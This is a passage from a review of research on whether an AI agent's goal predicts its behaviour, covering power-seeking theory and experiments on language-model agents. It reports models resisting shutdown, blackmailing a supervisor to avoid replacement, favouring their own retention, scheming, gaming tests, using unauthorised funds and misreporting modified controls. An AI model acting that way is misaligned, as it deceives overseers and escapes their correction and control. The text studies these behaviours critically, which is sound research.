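Recall the robot that can switch itself off or settle at the desk or the window, with rewards of 5, 3 and 1 distributed among these final states in six possible ways. A maximiser stays on in four of the six. Now suppose the robot picks at random among the states worth at least 2. In the four arrangements where being off is worth 5 or 3, it is one of two acceptable states, so the robot stays on half the time. In the other two, it always stays on. The average chance of staying on is

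(4 × ½ + 2 × 1) / 6 = 2/3

This is the same as for the maximiser. If the robot lowers its standard to zero and picks among all three states at random, the figure is again two-thirds. The average doesn't depend on how hard the robot pursues its reward, because two of the three states require it to be on.

Turner and Tadepalli call the property behind this result retargetability. A decision rule has settings, such as the reward for each state. The robot's rule is retargetable from "off" to "on" if, whenever its settings favour being off, swapping some of them makes it favour staying on. For the maximiser, swapping the rewards for "off" and "desk" does this. If a rule is retargetable, at least as many arrangements of its settings favour staying on as favour being off. The settings needn't be rewards. A robot that switches off if someone turns a dial to 1 and stays on at any number from 2 to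 6 is also retargetable, but a robot that switches off whatever its settings is not.

Retargetability tends to increase with ability. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards could not send it anywhere else. A method that can explore three more rooms could also reach a sword there. If the key in the first room is worth more than the sword, the trained agent may stay where it is. If the two values are swapped, it leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be easier to redirect, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

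It matters whether the agent picks its actions or its outcomes at random. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. A robot that chose each movement at random would probably never leave the corridor. A robot that picked a random destination and was competent at getting there would have to stay switched on to reach most destinations. Turner and Tadepalli consider redirection between actions less worrying than redirection between outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

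Turner and Tadepalli's results show that lower ambition doesn't by itself prevent an agent from seeking power if its settings are as likely to favor one outcome as another. Thorstad's objection to counting rearranged rewards applies here too, since the designers of a real robot don't choose its settings by shuffling them. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI system that seeks power over the world.

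The result also does not cover every quantilizer. Turner and Tadepalli prove it only for quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely. Suppose instead that the robot's trusted distribution gives 98 per cent to being off and 1 per cent each to the desk and the window. With q = 0.1, the robot stays on at most 2/0.1 = 20 per cent of the time, however anyone rearranges its rewards. It will therefore seldom deliver anything, even when its reward for doing so is high.

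### Aiming for a range

An agent can usually meet a modest goal in many ways, and some researchers have tried to specify how it should choose among them. SatisfIA, a volunteer project, designs agents that pursue "aspirations", which are sets of acceptable results. *AISC project SatisfIA AI that satisfies without overdoing it* gives the example of a butler asked for 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, within ten minutes, for at most a dollar, with at least a 95 per cent chance of success.

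*Aspiration-based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* describes the simplest version, in which the agent aims for a single average. Suppose the delivery robot should deliver five cups on average. If it takes the lift, it can then average anywhere from six to ten cups, and if it takes the stairs, anywhere from zero to two. It can take the lift with probability 0.75 and aim for six cups, and otherwise take the stairs and aim for two, because 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. Six or two then becomes its new target, and it makes its next choice in the same way.

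Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extended this to several measures at once in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. They proved that the agent meets its aspiration whenever that is possible, provided it has a correct model of a finite environment in which no situation recurs. The guarantee concerns averages, so a robot that should bring one cup could bring two half the time and none otherwise. Designers can ask for less variation or limit the probabilities of particular events, for example by requiring at least a 95 per cent chance that the coffee arrives and at most a 1 per cent chance that the vase breaks. The robot's behaviour under a penalty for broken vases depended on the length of the detour, but these limits rule out a greater risk to the vase however much time it would save.

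Many courses of action will usually satisfy an aspiration, so Dima and colleagues suggest choosing among them by separate safety criteria. One criterion is how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings from a given state if it malfunctioned or wanted to. Another is how far its behaviour departs from a default, such as what people do in similar tasks. They advise against simply minimising these measures, because that would bring back the problems of maximising. They prefer a random choice weighted towards safer actions.

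This partly answers Turner and Tadepalli. Suppose the robot in the corridor still accepts any state worth at least 2 but now prefers to be off whenever that is acceptable. It stays on in only two of the six arrangements, instead of two-thirds of the time. If its standard rises to 4, only the state worth 5 is acceptable, and the robot again stays on in four of the six, like the maximiser. A modest standard helps because it can leave more than one acceptable state for a safety criterion to choose between, so the outcome depends on whether that criterion is a good one.

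The designs don't resolve Armstrong's objection. *Aspiration-based designs 1 informal introduction* acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might cause others to maximise on its behalf, but leaves that problem outside the project's scope. Dima and colleagues ran the method on randomly generated decision trees to see how much computation the preparation takes, and found that it grew roughly in proportion to the number of measures. That is encouraging for using the method on larger problems, but it isn't evidence that the agents do less harm.

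SatisfIA also assumes that programmers write the decision rule by hand, so that they know its properties in advance. This excludes systems in which a single large neural network learns both what to expect and what to do. An evaluator can't look up whether such a system satisfices, quantilises or maximises, and has to infer this from its behaviour.

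## What do language-model agents do when their goal is known?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, sees the result and chooses again. A tester can write the agent's goal into the prompt, change its surroundings and watch what it does. If its behaviour changes while the goal stays the same, the goal can't explain the change. The agent may also have goals from its training that nobody wrote down, so these experiments show only how much the assigned goal predicts. Most of them measure propensity, or what a system tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it can do.

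### Do agents use their full ability?

Predictions from a goal usually assume that the agent will do what it can to achieve it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error of around 10 per cent. The model could measure any number of times and was told in the prompt that repeated measurements would help.

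The researchers first tested how accurately each model measured a block when it had nothing else to do. From this they worked out how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the larger task. They then scored each model as follows:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm but its towers average only 16 cm, it scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model with little ability can still score 1 if it uses all of that ability.

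Most models scored below 1 on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. GPT-4o built specified towers nearly perfectly, but it did no better than other models when it also had to work out what to build. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what it could have achieved.

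All eight models had the same goal in each task, so the differences between their scores came from the models. Each model's scores were fairly consistent from task to task, so an evaluator could learn something about a model's effort on one task by watching it on another. Everitt and colleagues also note that training may have given the models competing goals, such as finishing quickly. If so, a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of those goals, like the delivery robot that also aims not to bother the porter.

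The researchers ran these tests in early 2025, mostly on models released in 2024, and today's models are far more capable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports on a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, which had to find its way across a grid. The agent responded to the difficulty of the task and ignored irrelevant changes to the grid, as one would expect of an agent pursuing the goal. But goal-like cues unrelated to the task still biased its behaviour.

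Recent agents are also better at sticking to a goal over a long task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that were told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits and then pressured to do something else. Recent models mostly kept to the goal. But when they were given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from it, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. To predict what such an agent will do, an evaluator needs to know its history as well as its instructions.

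### A shortcut that breaks the rules

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on seven office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or submitting an analysis before the computer it runs on goes out of service. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules forbade in most conditions. The choice was similar to that of the delivery robot, which could take the porter's key card without permission. Some shortcuts involved taking resources or interfering with shutdown controls, two standard examples of instrumental convergence.

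Every model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 10 × 7 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs. A program detected shortcuts from what happened to the files and services, so the result didn't depend on the agent's own account of its conduct. After the researchers corrected two cases by hand, 86 runs (5.1 per cent) contained a shortcut.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
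|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 (1.9%) |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 (2.9%) |
| Baseline, with vague rules | 14 (6.7%) |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 (1.9%) |
| Baseline, with critical and existential stakes | 3 (1.4%) |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

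(Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for the baseline and the blocked procedure. The others follow from the total and from the differences they report.)

Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, while telling agents that success was critical did not raise it. This is roughly what we would expect from the key-card example. The card is much more useful to the robot when the ordinary lift is out of order, but if that lift works, making the coffee more important gives the robot little reason to take the card.

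The two conditions with a permitted shortcut isolate the effect of the shortcut's usefulness. Agents took it in 17 runs when it helped with the task and in only one when it didn't. In a later audit, other language models read the records of all 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the agent had used a shortcut to get the task done. In 78 of those 83, the agent connected the shortcut to the task in its own text, and in 74 it had tried the official procedure first. So knowing the goal helps predict when an agent will break a rule and which one.

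Knowing an agent's goal is a poor guide to whether it will take a shortcut to achieve it. In 210 runs, the official procedure was blocked and a shortcut was the only way to finish the task. The agents took the shortcut in 37 runs and left the task unfinished in most of the others. An observer who expected them to do whatever achieved the goal would have predicted the shortcut in every run.

All ten models had the same goals, but they took the shortcut at different rates. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, and together they accounted for 66.3 per cent of all cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it, and each of the other six did so in at most 6.5 per cent of runs. In one pair of runs with the official procedure blocked, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 both tried the approved steps and were left with the same budget shortfall. GPT-5.5 reported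 the shortfall and stopped, while GLM-5.1 covered it with money it had no authority to use and said the finance department could sort out the accounts later.

The rate also varied by task. It was about 10 per cent in three of the seven tasks, which produced 84.9 per cent of the cases, and 1.4 per cent in the other four. The tasks had different goals, which may explain part of this gap. But they also differed in their rules, tools and shortcuts, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these from those of the goals.

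Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on those three tasks, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4 of 18. So did stating the relevant rule in the prompt, or giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck. With the reminder, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from seven shortcuts in nine runs to none, while Gemini 3 Flash went from six to four. These are small numbers, but one added sentence seems to have greatly reduced shortcuts on the same tasks.

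The tasks were short and had no real users. With only three runs per combination, the figures for individual models are rough. Some agents may have suspected they were being tested without saying so, although the researchers found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of the 1,680 runs.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), which tests coding agents, also makes honest success impossible. It gives an agent a written specification and tests that contradict it, so the agent can pass the tests only by violating the specification. How often agents do this depends on the prompt, their access to the tests and the feedback they get. Whether passing the tests counts as success depends on what one takes the goal to be. If the goal was to meet the specification, an agent that passes has failed, much as the office robot would fail if it put a paperweight on the pressure pad.

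Other realistic tests have also found low rates. In *SysAdmin* (2026), researchers gave models ordinary system-administration tasks and found power-seeking in 1.82 per cent of cases, with low rates in all four conditions. The true rate may be lower, because human reviewers disagreed with the automatic judge on 11 of 51 flagged cases. The test could detect power-seeking, since it appeared readily when the researchers told models to pursue instrumental goals directly.

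Mia Hopman and co-authors studied self-preservation, resource acquisition and the protection of an agent's goals in *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (2026). According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the study also found low rates under realistic conditions, but the rates were highly sensitive to short prompt additions that encouraged the agent to act on its own initiative. The study counted only covert behaviour in pursuit of goals that nobody had assigned, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the 5.1 per cent in *Instrumental Choices*. The result still suggests that an evaluator who knows an agent's task but hasn't read the rest of its prompt could badly mispredict its behaviour.

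### Why did models resist being shut down?

The best-known test of Russell's coffee argument on language models comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation that first reported its results in 2025. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

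This seems to be what the coffee argument predicts, because a model can't finish the problems once it is off. But the researchers could change the result by changing the instructions and keeping the problems the same. When they told models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, though it stayed at 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task reduced its resistance only to 67 per cent. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

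Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reanalysed the experiment and attributed the result to ambiguous instructions. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had one instruction to solve the problems and another to let itself be shut down. The model's reasoning showed uncertainty about which instruction took priority, and sometimes considered whether getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so even when the researchers told it that a newer model would replace it. With the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

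They also went back to the original wording and asked the models to shut down only after they had finished the problems. All three complied every time. This is the clearest evidence in the dispute that the goal mattered, because the models stopped resisting when shutdown no longer kept them from finishing the problems.

A member of the Palisade team replied that the team had never claimed to find a survival drive, and agreed that the models resisted largely to complete their task. He added that a similar instruction had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. He also argued that finding a prompt that removes a particular behaviour is unsurprising and doesn't explain why the behaviour arises.

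How worrying the result is remains in dispute. One critic of the reanalysis argued that a model may work out that staying on would help with its task but still obey an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. Such a model would still have followed the logic of instrumental convergence, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful means. A co-author replied that a model which takes its goal from the prompt is much less dangerous than one with its own goal that persists across conversations, because people can also put limits in the prompt. On either view, knowing that the model's goal is to finish its maths isn't enough to predict whether it will allow a shutdown. An observer also has to know how it ranks that task against the instruction to comply, and Grok 4 evidently ranked them differently from GPT-5.

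Thorstad adds that the strongest resistance after clarification came from just one of the thirteen models, and that the maths problems had no harmful consequences. The experiment therefore gives little idea of what a model would do if continuing would hurt someone.

### Adding a goal and taking it away

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of giving an agent a goal by running 400 scenarios with and without one. In each scenario, the agent gets a harmless short task that it can complete honestly. Some versions of the prompt add a long-term goal, such as keeping the agent in use. Others add pressure, such as a warning that the agent will be replaced if it fails. An automatic monitor judged whether the agent had schemed, meaning that it covertly pursued an aim that conflicted with its task.

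Without pressure or a long-term goal, the monitor detected scheming in 22 to 32 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Pressure alone raised this by 2 to 8.5 percentage points. The long-term goal alone raised it to between 74 and 81 per cent in all four models for which Ruan and colleagues give figures, and adding pressure to the goal made little difference.

Here the goal explains more than anything else the researchers varied, but the result supports a weaker claim than Russell's coffee argument makes. Russell started from a harmless final goal and derived the robot's reason to stay on. Ruan and colleagues gave agents goals such as staying in use, which are themselves on the list of means that supposedly serve almost any final goal. An agent that acts to stay in use is much less surprising when its prompt tells it to. *SysAdmin* found the same thing when its researchers told models to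 pursue instrumental goals.

These percentages don't show how often agents scheme in ordinary work, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when given a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it. The models, which include o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old by current standards.

The monitor is another weak point. Ruan and colleagues compared it with human labels and found that it caught every run that people considered scheming. Its accuracy and its precision (the share of flagged runs that people also considered scheming) were both 83.03 per cent. These results are possible together only if the monitor flagged every run in the comparison. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that the monitor can recognise a run without scheming, and some of the scheming it found in runs without a long-term goal may be false alarms.

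Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, provides a test in the opposite direction. In its best-known scenario, which Thorstad recounts, a model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that a supervisor plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Some versions gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. Another gave it no explicit goal and said that its replacement would have exactly the same goals, so only the replacement itself was at stake. Most models still resorted to blackmail.

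The coffee argument doesn't predict this, because shutting down one robot doesn't stop the coffee from arriving if an equally good robot is ready to take over. In their explanations, some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be a mistake. Some doubted that the new model would really have the same goals, and others simply asserted that self-preservation was important. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including distrust of the set-up.

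*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which reviews this experiment on 16 models, notes that the scenario left harmful action as the only way for a model to protect its goal. A model that blackmailed the supervisor may therefore have been solving the problem it was given instead of trying to survive. The review also notes that the experiment covered only sudden crises, and not slower behaviour such as quietly gathering resources. So the contrast shows that models sometimes blackmail without an assigned goal, but not what they were trying to achieve.

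### Changing the agent's role

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's advice about replacing an AI system depends on which system it is told to play. In each of 1,000 scenarios, the model recommends whether a company should replace its current AI system with a candidate that scores up to 5 percentage points better on average. The model answers once as the current system and once as the candidate. Its self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it recommends keeping the current system when playing that system, but recommends switching when playing the candidate.

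A model acting only in the company's interest would score close to zero. Across 23 models, scores ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before answering. Reluctance to switch isn't always a sign of bias, since changing systems costs money. When Migliarini and colleagues asked models to judge as outsiders, the models also tended to keep the current system if the candidate was only slightly better. As the candidate's lead grew, models judging as outsiders came to favour it, while strongly biased models resisted longer when they played the current system.

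The researchers also tried adding a sentence to the prompt for two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering:

| Added to the prompt | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The model is honest, helpful and harmless | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| The company's interests come before the model's own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
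| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Telling the standard version to put the company first comes close to stating its goal outright. This instruction lowered its rate of reversals by 28 points, but its role still reversed its advice in nearly half of the scenarios. For the reasoning version, describing the new system as a continuation of the old one lowered the rate more than stating whose interests came first.

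A low rate can also mislead. In a separate test that used real models and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let almost any rival replace it, including some with worse scores. Its answers were consistent, but it may have been deferring to the challenger instead of weighing the evidence. A high rate is ambiguous too, because the models only wrote recommendations, and a model playing the current system may assume its role is to argue for that system, as a lawyer argues for a client.

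### Changing how far training has gone

Training can change an agent's behaviour even when its instructions stay the same. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through 16 saved versions. The model's developers first trained it on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

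At every stage, the researchers gave the model the same 76 written scenarios. In one, the model is organising a climate conference, its goal is to make the greatest possible difference to climate action, and it learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. It has to say what it would do, including anything people might not notice. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the answer showed instrumental behaviour such as deception or avoiding shutdown. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same answers as a check.

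| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After training on preferences | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 88.2% |

The rate rose and then fell by a factor of almost four, though the goals in the scenarios never changed. The fall also goes against a simple expectation that more reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to seek power. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that having its maths answers checked gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone. In a larger model from the same family, the rate was 35.5 per cent before preference training and reinforcement learning and 22.4 per cent afterwards, but they didn't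 test the stages in between.

The peak is the least certain part of the result. The judges agreed on 68.75 per cent of answers on average, but at step 200 their agreement was only slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The overall decline looks more reliable. Between the first stage and the last, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental answers and three started to. But there were only 76 scenarios, so each one changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points.

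The researchers limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which may also have affected the results. Reinforcement learning often makes a model reason for longer. If it did so here, the limit may have cut off more of the later answers before the model reached its plan, leaving the judges with less to object to.

The model also only described what it would do, and a model's description can differ from its actions. In *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in one final report that it had avoided bypassing certain controls, when it had modified them. A model that learns to describe fewer such plans therefore may not carry out fewer of them.

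## Can a language model's goals be measured well enough to predict from?

In most of these experiments, a tester wrote the goal into the prompt. An evaluator of an unfamiliar system has to estimate its goal first, and then needs to know how much the estimate helps predict what the system will do. Researchers have tried to measure this, some for agents in general and others for language models.

### How much better than guessing?

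*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses Dennett's intentional stance to define a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming the agent pursues a given goal than by guessing uniformly.

To get from the goal to actions, MacDermott and colleagues assume the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility, which for a single decision is the Boltzmann rule. They then choose the β that fits the agent best. For a choice among n actions,

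MEG = max over β of the average of [log P(action | situation, goal, β) − log(1/n)]

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a junction each morning, where one turn leads to desk 12 and the other away from it. A uniform guess gives each turn a probability of 1/2, and the natural logarithm of 1/2 is −0.693. If the robot always turns towards the desk, a very large β gives that turn a probability of almost 1, whose logarithm is almost 0. Its MEG is therefore 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it turns towards the desk 90 per cent of the time, the best-fitting rule gives that turn a probability of 0.9. The average logarithm is then 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.325, and MEG is 0.37. At 80 per cent MEG is 0.19, and for a robot that turns at random it is 0.

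A robot that always turned away from desk 12 would also score 0.69, but with a negative β, because "it avoids desk 12" predicts its turns just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign for such cases.

The researchers tested the measure on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell for a perfect agent when they enlarged the goal region, because more ways of behaving would then reach the goal by chance. But the score stayed high when they let a program search for the utility function that fitted best. The program could choose one that rewarded only the goal squares nearest the agent, and this narrower goal predicted the agent's behavior better, although it wasn't the goal the agent had been given.

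The score can't distinguish final goals from instrumental ones either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. If the robot can influence the delivery only by reaching the lift, an observer would find a high score for "reach the lift" whether or not the robot values reaching it for its own sake.

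The score depends on what the observer allows the goal to be about. If the goal can be about the agent's own actions, any agent that acts deterministically can get the maximum score, by the same construction as Shah's function U. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be of little use to score a language model on the text it outputs.

### The mouse without cheese

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen deny that such scores are objective. They start with MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse that can go left or right for a piece of cheese, and take the cheese away. The mouse can no longer affect whether it gets cheese, so its MEG for cheese is 0 however it behaves. MacDermott and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a system shouldn't get credit for a goal it can't affect. But a mouse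 that searches desperately gets the same score as one that wanders about. The delivery robot would have the same problem on any day when the café was shut.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse affects the outcome depends on whether the observer models the two routes as leading to one result or two.

Another difficulty is how finely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or only to have it. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached. Goals are even harder to infer when there are other agents. If two mice compete for the cheese, one that moves away from it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The calculations quickly become infeasible once each mouse has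 to reason about the other.

They also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because researchers looking for goals in those models usually read activations while the model runs, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did, rather than raw weights.

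Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. One possible reply is that these measures can still be useful in suitable settings.

A forecaster can accept that conclusion, since forecasting requires a model that fits. But MEG measures fit to behaviour the observer has already seen. Suppose an observer watching the robot that follows the red lamp gives 95 per cent probability to whichever turn leads towards the assumed goal. While the lamp stands on desk 12, "it goes to desk 12" and "it goes to the lamp" both beat guessing by log 0.95 − log 0.5 = 0.64 nats a trip. If someone then moves the lamp to desk 20, down the other corridor, the lamp hypothesis still gains 0.64 nats a trip, but the desk hypothesis scores log 0.05 − log 0.5 = −2.30, far worse than guessing.

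An observer who recalculated MEG on the later trips alone would miss this failure. The robot now always turns away from desk 12, so a negative β fits its behavior perfectly and "desk 12" scores 0.69 again. To catch the failure, the forecaster has to fit the model before the change and score that same model afterwards. Studies of language models have run somewhat similar tests, but the new cases differ from the old ones much more in some studies than in others.

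### An agent's map and its plan

Everitt and colleagues compared what models did with what they could do. Raghu Arghal and co-authors, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, wanted to compare an agent's actions with its apparent beliefs. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of each grid and moved through it one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from empty rooms to mazes. There were ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and the agent attempted each grid ten times.

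On average, about 87 per cent of the agent's moves lay on a shortest route, ranging from 100 per cent in empty rooms to 67 per cent in mazes, so the assigned goal predicted most of what it did. The goal predicted less well when the researchers put a useless key on the grid. The agent picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. The assigned goal could not predict which of two equally short routes the agent would take, but when one of them ran past a useless key, the agent collected the key 67 per cent of the time.

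To find out what the agent believed about the grid, the researchers trained probes, small networks that read information off a model's activations. The better type of probe identified around 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. The researchers then worked out which moves would have been best if the decoded map were accurate. About 82 per cent of the agent's moves were best on that map, slightly fewer than on the real grid. But on average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, so the agent may have made some of its mistakes because its map was inaccurate and not because it neglected the goal. Some of that 58 per cent must be luck. In open space two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so any inaccurate map will make a few wrong moves look right.

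Another probe predicted the agent's plan, its next ten moves, all at once. The best version got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded after the model had finished reasoning, and 41.5 per cent of the time from those recorded before. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The probe got all of the first five moves right in at most 7.3 per cent of cases.

There is no sign that the internal plan predicted the agent's actions better than the goal did. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the probe had to name the exact move, while any move along a shortest route counted as a correct prediction from the goal. The mazes come closest to a fair comparison because they have no circular paths, so the goal picks out a single best move. The goal predicted 66.6 per cent of moves in the mazes, where the agent performed worst, and this was almost exactly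 the probe's rate over all the grids. Knowing the goal did about as well as reading the plan, without access to the model's internals. A plan ought to be most useful in open rooms, where the goal leaves several moves equally good.

It is also unclear whether the probes found what determines the agent's choices. Those choices didn't change when Arghal and colleagues altered activations in a single layer, at the positions the probes read. They changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

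### Utilities from forced choices

Nobody has to assign a language model a goal in order to ask what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, repeatedly and in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

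Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent.

Such utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. They also asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That is impressive for an open question, but a forecaster who relied on the fitted utilities would still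 be wrong more than a third of the time.

Their most striking results were exchange rates between lives in different countries. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated these rates by fitting a utility curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to each country, where N is the number of lives. If a is the same for both countries, the rate is e raised to the power (b for Japan − b for the United States)/a. A rate of ten to one therefore requires a difference in b of only 2.3 × a. If a model hardly responds to the number of lives, a is very small, and even a slight difference in b produces an enormous rate. The ten-to-one rate may therefore partly reflect GPT-4o's weak response to the number of lives, rather than a low value placed on Americans. Responding to critics, Mazeika said that the rates came much closer to one when the models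 could reason before answering.

The procedure hides other information that matters to a forecaster. A model that always picks the first option will look indifferent once the researchers average over both orders, though anyone who knew the order could predict its choice perfectly. A model's answer to a question without context is also a poor guide to what it would choose after a long conversation or while playing another character.

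Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the claim of coherence directly in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After discarding unclear cases, they had 100 sets. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, twenty times each. If a model values what varies within a set, it should never choose a more desirable version less often than a less desirable one when each is compared with the same unrelated outcome.

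When models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the higher one 97 per cent of the time, so they understood the order. When they compared the rungs with unrelated outcomes, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-rung sequences kept that order. Larger models did not do clearly better. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74 per cent and the full GPT-5.4 scored 59 per cent. Reasoning often helped, raising the smallest GPT-5.4 model from 25 to 58 per cent, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

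This test is strict in that a single small dip fails the whole sequence, but a model that ignored the rungs altogether would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 may have benefited from this. It had the highest score, 80 per cent, but its average win rate hardly rose from the bottom of the ladder to the top.

The language models' preferences were incoherent by a strict standard but still quite predictable, which matters more here. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 80 per cent of the comparisons and used it to forecast the rest. Given one comparison that went to the ladder and one that went to the rival, it assigned the ladder a higher probability in the first about 92 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent when the researchers shuffled the rungs.

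### Consistent choices, several goals

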